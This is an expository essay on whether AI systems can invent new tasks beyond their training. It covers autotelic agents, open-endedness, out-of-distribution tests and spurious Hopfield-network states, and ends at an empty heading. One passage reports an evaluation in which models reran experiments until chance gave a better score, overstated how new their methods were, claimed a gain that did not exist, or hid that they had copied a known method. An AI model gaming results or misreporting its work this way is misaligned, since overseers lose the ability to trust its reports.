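# Can an artificial system invent its own new tasks by following associations in its memory, beyond what it was trained on?

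## What does the question ask?

Task invention means that a machine comes up with things to do that nobody gave it. Most AI systems don't need to do this, because engineers and users supply their tasks, such as winning a game, translating a page or fixing a program. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island but no task. Around its eleventh hour there, it set out ten cubes in a triangle, like bowling pins, and planned to roll a rock at them.

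The bowling game may count as an invention in one sense but not in another, so it helps to consider its origin, route, novelty and worth separately.

Origin concerns who supplied the task. A goal is self-generated if the system produced it while running and no person or fixed list supplied it. Bowling fits that definition, and nobody had typed the word "bowling" into the agent's instructions. But people had written a file that described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and a small program prompted it to go on whenever it stopped, so someone could reasonably reply that the agent was still following orders to be curious.

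Route concerns how the agent got to the task. An association is a link by which one stored item calls up another, through similarity, shared context or past co-occurrence. About an hour before the bowling, the same agent had set up a ring as a basketball hoop, so perhaps one sport called up the next, or perhaps a heavy object and a dozen light ones were enough to suggest bowling. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for either. Cloos and colleagues recorded what the agent wrote and did, but they do not identify the mechanism that produced it. A system might also arrive at a task by random sampling, or by calculating where its predictions are worst, and the result could look the same from outside.

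Whether a task is new depends on what it is compared with. Bowling was new to the island, which did not exist when the model was trained, but it was not new to the world, and certainly not to the text the model learned from. No one can check the claim that "the agent did something new" until the comparison is specified.

A task's worth depends on whether the system can do it and whether it learns anything by trying. The agent had enough cubes and a rock it could throw, and it expected the task to be a good test of how collisions spread. Hardly anyone has stacked cubes in an order set by the digits of pi, but doing so would teach the agent almost nothing.

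### Goals, training and agents

A goal is the state or result that a system is trying to bring about, here a set of toppled cubes. A task is a goal together with a way of telling whether it has been reached, such as a count of the cubes that moved. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems that set their own goals, writes this as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. If a robot arm has to bring a block to a certain spot, $z_g$ is the coordinates of the spot, and $R_g$ might return 1 when the block is within some small distance of it and 0 otherwise. The survey calls the whole pair a goal, and uses "task" for a complete learning problem, including the environment. A system needs the test as much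 as the description, because it can't learn from practice if it can't tell when it has reached the goal.

Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes the standard version. Someone collects examples, each an input $x$ with its correct output $y$. A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from $y$, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. We can treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution $P(x, y)$, called the training distribution. An example is out of distribution if it has very low or no probability under $P$. Nobody can write down $P$ for the text of the internet, so anyone who says that a model went beyond its training distribution has to say what test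 they used instead.

A language model is a network trained in this way on text, where $x$ is a stretch of writing and $y$ is the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

The word "agent" has two uses that are easy to mix up. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. Such an agent gathers its own experience, and its weights change as a result. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and a program executes it and adds the outcome to the text that the model reads next. The island agent was a language-model agent, and its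 weights never changed.

Jiang and colleagues argue that gathering its own experience mostly doesn't take a system beyond its training distribution, because the experience comes from a simulator, and a simulator with a fixed set of settings can offer only what its designers built it to simulate. Their running example is a virtual assistant. If it is trained on one fixed collection of conversations, it goes out of date as soon as there is news it has not seen, and it has much the same trouble if it practises in one fixed simulation.

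### Where the memories are

If a system finds new tasks through its memory, it matters which memory it uses. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, distinguishes three places where a language model can hold information.

The model's weights store what it learned in training as numbers that make some continuations more likely than others, not as a list of facts. This is one reason models state falsehoods so fluently. The weights stop changing when training ends, and altering them later is expensive and can destroy older knowledge.

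The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its latest actions. The largest windows hold millions of word-pieces. Filling them takes a lot of computation, and models tend to use text at the beginning and end but miss text in the middle.

External memory consists of notes, files or databases outside the model that the model can write and later read. People can inspect and correct it, and updating it takes little effort. But searching it takes time and may return irrelevant material that hinders the model.

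Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), classifies memory differently. It groups the temporary caches that a model keeps while reading its context with the weights, since both are internal states. It then separates them by how long they last, because an edit to the weights can outlast the session, while a cache may not. Duration is probably the more useful distinction for task invention, since a system can build on an earlier task only if some trace of it remains. On the island, the agent lost its context every hour but kept its text files.

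An associative memory is searched by content, so a system can retrieve an item using part of it or something related to it. In many external memories, a program turns each note and the current query into long lists of numbers, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. The island agent's whole knowledge file instead went into the context at the start of each session, along with one-line summaries of past events. If one memory led to another, that happened inside the model's processing, which no log records. "Following associations" can thus mean either a lookup that an engineer can trace step by step or something implicit in a network, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

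### Three levels of task invention

Systems differ in how much of a task they can make up themselves. A useful concept for comparing them is the goal space, the set of all goals a system can represent.

At the lowest level, the system chooses from a list of objectives written by engineers. Each objective has its own reward, and the goal is a position on the list. In one 2018 system, cited in a survey by Colas and colleagues, the objectives were to reach particular objects, such as guitars and keys. Choosing well may speed up the system's learning a good deal, but engineers still have to write every objective.

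At the next level, the system composes new goals in a goal language it has been given. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example, IMAGINE, which was built for a flat simulated world of objects such as animals, plants and furniture. Its goals are short sentences with one of three verbs, "go", "grasp" and "grow", and the grammar yields 256 goals that the agent can actually achieve. A simulated companion uses such sentences to describe what the agent has just achieved. The agent then makes up new sentences by swapping words that have appeared in otherwise identical sentences. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable, so the agent can turn the known goal "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even if the companion has never described that outcome.

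This is about the simplest form of association by shared context that a program could have. It also produces "grow red lamp", which is grammatical but impossible, so even in this toy case a new task may not be worthwhile. The companion never utters a certain set of test sentences. These are out of distribution in the exact sense that their words all occur in the training sentences but their combinations do not.

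IMAGINE will never generate the goal of putting the lamp behind the lion, however long it runs, because its grammar has no "behind". *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) uses a richer language, a small programming language in which each goal is a program that produces a score. The researchers translated games that people had made up in an experiment into this language, then generated new, human-like games in it. The language can express far more than "go", "grasp" and "grow", but it still limits which goals can be generated, because researchers fixed it beforehand.

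At the highest level, the system extends the goal language. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has ready-made skills, such as stacking, but no vocabulary for describing the world. If the robot stacks successfully once and fails once, but its current model predicted success both times, the model's vocabulary lacks a distinction that matters. SkillWrapper then gives the two cases to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that here handles both images and text, and prompts it for a predicate, a statement that is true of one case and false of the other. It does the same when a success and a failure appear as the same change in the robot's description of the world. It keeps the new predicate only if it helps account for the whole record of attempts. Each added predicate lets the robot tell more situations apart, which gives it more states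 that could serve as goals. The system invents this vocabulary, but people still give it the problems to solve.

A system that extends its vocabulary also has to think of tasks that need the new terms. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that failed to do this. A language model proposes new predicates and new descriptions of actions, and tries them out on practice goals. The system keeps an addition if it lets the agent achieve goals it could not achieve before. One of the final test environments required the agent to put one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. But every practice goal the language model proposed involved a single object or the agent's own state, never a relation between two objects. So even when the model proposed a predicate for "next to", it could not help the agent achieve any of the practice goals. All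 the methods in the comparison succeeded less than 15% of the time in that environment.

Language-model agents are hard to place on this scale. Their goals are written in a natural language such as English, which already has words for bowling and nearly everything else people do. Bowling with a rock is therefore a composition in a given language, though a very large one. SkillWrapper raises the same difficulty, because its predicates are new to the robot but presumably not to the foundation model that suggested them. The level a system reaches depends partly on what is counted as part of the system.

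### How the idea developed

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found the term "open-ended" applied to intelligent machines as early as 1969. Reader, who used it that year, argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so no finite comparison could prove a machine their equal. Reader also argued that a machine could keep up with people only by learning.

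A mechanism for such learning came around 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber gave learning programs a form of curiosity. Schmidhuber (2010) describes two versions. In the 1990 version, a controller earned an internal reward in proportion to the prediction errors of its world model, the part of the system that forecasts what it will observe next. A screen of random static would therefore keep producing reward, because it stays unpredictable even when there is nothing further to learn. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, tied the reward to improvement instead. The system sought situations where it had learned to expect further learning, by maximising the expected rate of change in the reliability of its own predictions. In a test environment with random elements, it could outperform earlier systems that explored by methods such as random search.

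Researchers now call this kind of reward, which the system computes internally, intrinsic motivation. Curiosity about predictions does not by itself involve goals. Colas and colleagues contrast it with rewards for competence, which an agent earns by achieving goals it set itself. They call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

Artificial life and developmental robotics also took up the question. Artificial life researchers, who study evolution in simulated organisms, wanted to know why nature keeps producing new forms while most evolutionary programs settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. This continuing production of new forms came to be called open-ended evolution. Developmental robotics researchers modeled their work on how children develop. Around 2000, Weng and colleagues proposed that a robot should develop its abilities by interacting with the world,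 including abilities for tasks its programmers did not know about when they wrote the program. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish between looking for open-endedness in the environment and looking for it in the agent. Progress on the agent side was slow. In 2023, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* noted that most artificial agents still relied on predefined goal representations and could rarely reshape them, and proposed having a language model suggest the goals.

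In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the shortage of tasks the "problem problem": researchers need ever more varied and interesting environments to train their agents in, and building them by hand is as laborious as designing video games. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended when an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. They think training on bigger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this property on its own.

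Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game of Go for one. A lone player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game has occupied people for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose letting learners set problems for one another, so that each learner's solution becomes the next one's problem, though they grant that this can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A machine that draws new tasks out of its own memory is closer to the lone player, except that it has a large store of other people's games to recombine.

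## What would count as going beyond the training distribution?

Suppose a system recombines games in its memory into one that nobody has played. Different tests give different answers about whether it has gone beyond its training. The most precise tests, which involve probabilities and geometry, are so easy to pass that passing them means little.

### Missing text and low probability

The simplest check is to search the training data for the output. This catches copying, but not much else. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ ways to multiply one ten-digit number by another, far more than there are words in any training set. Almost none of them appear in the data, so a model that gets one right has probably just applied a procedure that appeared many times in its training data. A single typo is also enough to make a copied paragraph count as new. And the idea can be in the training data even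 if the wording isn't, as with the island agent's bowling. Outsiders can run the search only if the developer publishes the training data, and few do.

Low probability is not enough to show that a text is "out of distribution", although it sounds like a more principled criterion because it matches the term's meaning. Every long text has a very low probability. If a model gives each word one chance in ten, an ordinary paragraph of 100 words has a probability of $10^{-100}$.

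Comparing texts of the same length helps only a little, because a strange output can still be more probable than any single ordinary one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would conclude that someone had swapped the coin. There are so many ordinary sequences that each has only a tiny share of the total probability.

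A claim that a task was improbable is meaningful only if it specifies which model assigned the probability and in what context. The true distribution of internet text is unknown, so researchers may fall back on the probabilities that the model itself assigns. But a language model samples its words from those same probabilities, so most of what it writes will look typical by that measure, even if it looks odd to anyone else. The probabilities also change with the context. "Bowling" is an unlikely first word for a plan, but it is much likelier after a description of ten light cubes and a heavy rock.

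### Outside the hull of the examples

A geometrical test avoids probabilities. We can treat each training example as a point in space, with one coordinate for each number that describes it, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The convex hull of the examples is the set of all their weighted averages, that is, every point

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad \text{with every } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

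The convex hull of a set of points on a flat sheet is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around them. A prediction about a point inside the hull of the training data is interpolation, and one about a point outside it is extrapolation. Leaving the hull would be a good definition of going beyond the training data if learning systems did well inside it and badly outside it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this picture is wrong, because with more than about 100 dimensions practically every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi (1988) about $N$ points drawn uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball, followed by one more. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the others goes to 1 if $N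 > 2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N < 2^{d/2}/d$. The threshold is around $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions and close to $10^{28}$ for 200. The photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have 150,528 dimensions.

This is because in many dimensions nearly all of the space is near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball, that same 5% contains more than 99% of the volume. A new point will almost certainly land in that outer shell, and there are hardly ever enough examples further out to enclose it.

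Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues tested handwritten digits, small colour pictures and ImageNet photographs. They took patches from the centre of each image and counted how many test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches. The share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and was negligible long before they reached full image size.

The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. This is true even if images vary in only a few underlying ways, such as the angle of the camera, and so lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Even data that lie along a single curve need exponentially many examples if the curve bends through many dimensions.

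Another objection is that a trained network recodes each image's raw pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and new images may fall inside the hull once they are recoded. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that turns each image into 512 numbers. When they kept ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

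Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, got the opposite result. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, which recodes the input a final time before the answer, most test examples were inside the hull. So whether a network is interpolating may depend on the network and the layer examined. I don't think settling this matters much, because both papers reject the hull as a guide to performance. Balestriero and colleagues point out that networks do very well on points outside it, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that various measures of closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

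Falling outside the convex hull of the raw training data is too weak a test for task invention. A network that labels a new photograph of a dog passes it without inventing a task.

### New combinations and new kinds of part

It is often more useful to ask whether a task's parts are new or only their arrangement. Suppose each task consists of one action and one object, such as "polish the kettle". With 1,000 actions and 1,000 objects, there are a million pairs. If training showed 10,000 of them, the other 99% are unseen, but every part is familiar. If someone picked the 10,000 pairs at random, each action would appear in about ten of them, and there would be only about a 4% chance that at least one action was missing.

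A program that picks an action and an object at random will therefore produce an unseen task 99 times out of 100. Adding a place to each task, again from a list of 1,000, makes a billion possible tasks, and 10,000 examples cover only a thousandth of one percent of them. New combinations are very easy to produce, but many, such as "fold the lake", are useless.

Many of them aren't even out of distribution. If the training pairs were drawn at random from the million, every unseen pair was as likely to be drawn as every seen one. But in IMAGINE, the system that made up goals by swapping words, the held-out sentences have zero probability under the distribution of the simulated companion's descriptions, because the companion never utters them. We can't tell these cases apart from the examples alone, without knowing how they were chosen.

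The result of the hull test also depends heavily on how we code the pairs. We could give each action and each object its own coordinate, 2,000 in all, and code each pair with a 1 for its action, a 1 for its object and 0s elsewhere. Every pair is then a corner of the shape that all the pairs form, so all 990,000 unseen pairs lie outside the hull of the seen ones. If we instead describe each pair by two numbers, such as the force the action takes and the weight of the object, nearly all of the unseen pairs will probably lie inside the hull.

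The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity brings familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity produces something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a style of painting. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

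Drawing an unseen pair is combinational creativity. It is also exploratory in a weak sense, since the program picks a new item from a list of a million pairs that was fixed in advance. These two kinds of creativity tend to merge in systems with an explicit grammar. Adding a new kind of part is closer to transformational creativity. One extra action adds only 1,000 pairs to the million, but the system could not have expressed any of them before. The predicates that SkillWrapper added to its robot's vocabulary are a modest example.

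A new kind of part is harder to define for a language model. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, made when chemists thought carbon atoms formed open strings. The words "carbon" and "ring" already existed, but Kekulé changed which structures chemists would consider. A language model has no written list of the ideas it can produce, so nobody can look up whether a particular idea was missing from it. We could sample the model thousands of times to see whether the idea ever appears, but that is the low-probability test again and has the same problems.

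Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, thinks there is a barrier to language models going beyond their training distribution, and uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as the test case. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction infers a general rule from many observations, deduction derives the consequences of premises, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what we see. Induction can't account for Einstein's theory, because he had very few relevant observations. Deduction can't either, because it starts from premises and can't explain how Einstein arrived at his. Zahavy concludes that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions, but that its structure prevents it from coming up with those assumptions. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes grounding models in physically consistent simulations of the world.

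The argument about Einstein seems right to me, but the conclusion about language models doesn't follow from it. A model that has read many accounts of how people arrived at hypotheses might learn to propose them, much as it learned to do proofs. Whether it can is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of one law of gravity it produced a different wrong law for each system, which supports Zahavy. But in May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed some 80 years earlier. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual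 advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. So there may be no sharp line between a new combination and a new kind of part, and a long enough chain of small abstractions might gradually lead from one to the other.

### New to whom?

All of these tests compare an output with the training data, whereas Hughes and colleagues compare it with what an observer can predict. In their definition of open-endedness, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, game strategies or tasks, and an observer keeps a statistical model of the sequence. The observer's error, or loss, in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to time $t$ is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

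The condition for novelty is

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Suppose the observer stops learning at time $t$ and keeps predicting from what they already know. For any artifact produced after $t$, there will be a later one that is harder for them to predict, on average.

The condition for learnability is

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

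Here we keep the artifact fixed, and an observer who has seen a longer history must predict it better than one who has seen a shorter history. A student of aeroplane design who has studied the first 50 models should predict the 60th better than one who has studied only ten, even though the 60th is stranger than any of those 50.

Random noise fails the condition for novelty because later output is no harder to predict than earlier output. Suppose a machine prints random digits, each equally likely. Once an observer has watched long enough to learn these odds, their expected loss is about 3.3 bits per digit, whether they are predicting the next digit or the millionth. The loss stays constant even though the machine will keep printing sequences that nobody has seen before.

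Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that shows noise, with a different random pattern on each channel, while someone keeps switching to a new channel. Every switch may surprise the viewer, but the old channels provide no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help predict it and the television fails the learnability condition. Their definition improves on an earlier one by Sigaud and colleagues, which only required that the process always eventually generate something new to the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that their version can exclude white noise on a screen, which never stops looking new.

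The program that draws random pairs fails to be open-ended for the same reason as the digit machine. An observer who knows the two lists needs about 20 bits to specify each draw, and the last draw is no harder to predict than the first. Yet 99% of the program's output is missing from the training data, so a system can go beyond its training set, by the plainest measure, without being open-ended.

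A system can also seem open-ended without going beyond its training data. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order. New articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help them understand later ones, so the sequence is open-ended for that person until their memory fills up. A language model that recited those articles would be open-ended for that reader for a while, even if it had seen every sentence in training, but not for an observer who could model the whole training set.

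The definition therefore requires us to name an observer, which need not be a person. In *ROTATE*, by Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), the observer is a learning agent. They train it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners by generating partners that it handles badly but could learn to work with, and they call the process open-ended because the partners remain both novel and learnable for that agent. A human observer might soon find the same partners boring. Hughes and colleagues give people a special status among observers because the aim is to produce things that people value.

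Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer pays attention to. Hughes and colleagues put "interestingness" into the loss, so whatever the observer tries to predict counts as interesting. Two people with the same history could disagree about whether a system is open-ended because one follows the colours and the other the shapes.

The definition also applies to a sequence, so we can't use it to decide whether one game of bowling with a rock was new. We still have to compare that single output with what the system had seen.

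By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because it eventually stops surprising that observer. But they allow for a possible exception that is relevant to associations in memory. A model's output also depends on its context, which could in principle let it keep recombining concepts indefinitely, if something outside the model checks which combinations are good.

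### Controlling what the model has seen

A more direct approach is to use a test whose answer cannot be in the training data. The simplest way is to build a new environment after training has ended, like the cube-bowling agent's island. This guarantees that the environment itself was not in the training data, though the data may cover in detail the kinds of things one can do there.

Another way is to withhold knowledge from the training data. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for general AI by training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

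Several groups have tried something similar, and 张 describes two attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described physical observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea further. It failed on most questions, producing sentences that sounded like the physics of the time but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

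Nick Levine and colleagues chose 1930 as their cutoff, but dates on historical documents are sometimes wrong, and digitising them can introduce errors. So their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If it had predicted a later discovery, they would have had to rule out that its training data already described that discovery.

A failure in such a test is also hard to interpret. There is much less text from before 1900 than from today, so the model may just be weak, and a weak model would fail at many tasks that require no originality. Success would be ambiguous too. By 1911 physicists already had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had a geometry of curved spaces. It would be remarkable for a model to put these together, but people could still argue about whether it had found a new combination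 or a new kind of part.

These experiments also test only part of task invention, because Hla chose the phenomena and even gave the model the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. A physicist in 1911 had to work out that gravity was the problem to work on, and giving a model the right puzzle removes that step.

The research group Epoch AI used a much more recent discovery so that it could test strong models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was too new to be in the training data of two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.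 Epoch AI then compared the resulting improvement with SDPO's.

Sol reached 15% of SDPO's gain after accounting for how much its method slowed training, or 35% on a more generous reading. It seems to have done this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its technique produced none. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

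Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, didn't match its results either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it was given for the name, but didn't mention SDPO in its account of what it did. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So at least part of the failure was in carrying out the idea, and the test can't show how much came from not having the idea. The test also covers only one technique in one field, so it doesn't establish that the models can't invent.

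Boden's book calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A system that passed these tests by rediscovering general relativity or SDPO would be creative only in the psychological sense. Researchers use old discoveries because they already know that the answer exists and is good, which they could not know in advance about a new one.

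### A new answer to an old question

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have leaked into the training data, because no proof existed at the time. The hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

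So the solution was historically as well as psychologically new, but the task was 167 years old. Before Claude started, mathematicians had already set the goal by stating the hypothesis precisely, and people had long considered it worth proving. A test of success also existed, because a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. The Erdős conjecture follows the same pattern.

A new task can have a familiar kind of solution. "Count the pebbles under the blue lamp" may be a task that nobody has ever set, but anyone who can count can do it. Famous open problems are tasks that people have already set, so solving them is weak evidence about whether a system can find its own problems.

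It may still be relevant, though. A proof of that length contains a vast number of intermediate statements, most of which mathematicians had presumably never written down. Deciding to prove one of them sets a small new task with its own goal and check. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore probably chose some of those smaller tasks itself, although all of them served a goal that Riemann had supplied.

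## Can following associations lead to something that was never stored?

Recall can end at something that was never stored. If it could only return what a memory already contains, following associations would never lead to a new task. Unstored results occur even in the Hopfield network, one of the simplest models of associative memory, and an example with eight units is small enough to check by hand.

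### How a Hopfield network recalls

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recovers a whole memory from any large enough part of it. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of these values. A weight connects each pair of units.

The network stores patterns by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. For each pattern, it adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value, and subtracts 1 if they have different values. For $K$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^K$, this gives

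$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \quad (i \ne j), \qquad W_{ii} = 0.$$

To recall something, we set the units to a cue $x$ and update them one at a time. Each unit computes its input from the other units,

$$h_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j,$$

and takes the sign of the result. Recall ends when no unit would change any more.

It always does end, because each change lowers a quantity called the energy,

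$$E(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} x_i x_j.$$

When unit $i$ changes its value, the energy $E$ falls by $2|h_i|$. There are finitely many possible states, so the energy must eventually stop falling. We can picture the energy as a landscape with a stable state at the bottom of each valley. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

Suppose the network has eight units and stores three patterns:

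$$\begin{aligned} A &= (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-) \\ B &= (+,+,-,-,+,+,-,-) \\ C &= (+,-,+,-,+,-,+,-) \end{aligned}$$

Any two of these patterns agree in four units and differ in the other four. Suppose the cue is $A$ with units 4 and 5 missing, and the missing values count as 0. The input to unit 4 is then +2 and the input to unit 5 is −2, so the network sets unit 4 to plus and unit 5 to minus, whichever it updates first, and recovers $A$.

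### A state that nobody stored

If we let the three patterns vote on each unit, the majority is

$$M = (+,+,+,-,+,-,-,-).$$

$M$ agrees with each stored pattern in six units and disagrees in two, so its overlap with each is $(6-2)/8 = 0.5$. To see whether it is stable, it helps to rewrite the input as

$$h_i = A_i (A \cdot x) + B_i (B \cdot x) + C_i (C \cdot x) - 3x_i,$$

where $A \cdot x$ is the number of units in which $A$ and $x$ agree minus the number in which they differ. The last term removes each unit's connection to itself. For $M$, all three of these products are 4, so $h_i = 4(A_i + B_i + C_i) - 3M_i$.

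| Unit | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $M$ | Calculation | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 4 × 3 − 3 | +9 |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | 4 × 1 − 3 | +1 |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | 4 × 1 − 3 | +1 |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | 4 × (−1) + 3 | −1 |
| 5 | − | + | + | + | 4 × 1 − 3 | +1 |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | 4 × (−1) + 3 | −1 |
| 7 | − | − | + | − | 4 × (−1) + 3 | −1 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | 4 × (−3) + 3 | −9 |

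Each unit's input has the same sign as its current value, so no unit changes and $M$ is stable. $M$ has an energy of −12, compared with −20 for each stored pattern, so it is a shallower energy minimum.

The network can reach $M$ without an odd starting point. Suppose the cue is $A$ with a mistake in unit 4, $(+,+,+,-,-,-,-,-)$. The input to unit 4 is +5 and the input to unit 5 is +1, so either unit would become positive if it were updated first, while the other six would stay as they are. With the same weights, cue and rule, the result depends on which of the two changes first. If unit 4 does, the network corrects the mistake and recovers $A$. If unit 5 does, the network ends at $M$.

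This network has 256 possible states, 14 of which are stable. Three are the stored patterns, and three are the same patterns with all signs reversed. The other eight are mixtures like $M$, some of which include one or more of the patterns with reversed signs.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Spin-glass models of neural networks*, found that mixtures are a general feature of such networks. They allowed some randomness in the updates, with the amount set by a parameter called temperature. As the temperature falls, the stored patterns and their reversals become stable first. Below 0.46 times the temperature at which this happens, specific mixtures of the stored patterns also become stable.

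But mixtures need room. In a very large network without randomness, they appear only when there are fewer than about 0.03 patterns per unit, according to *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*. Recall itself works up to about 0.14 patterns per unit, with less than 1.5% of units wrong, and then fails abruptly. With 1,000 units and random patterns, that means mixtures up to about 30 memories and useful recall up to about 140. (The eight-unit example exceeds both limits, but it gets away with it because its patterns are exactly balanced against each other.)

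The type of unit also affects whether mixtures of stored patterns are stable. In *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, Roudi and Treves (2003) studied networks of units that stay silent below a threshold and then respond in proportion to their input, roughly as neurons do. They found that mixtures of equally weighted patterns were almost never stable in these networks. So an associative memory can produce something nobody stored, depending on how it is built and how full it is.

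### Moving on without a new cue

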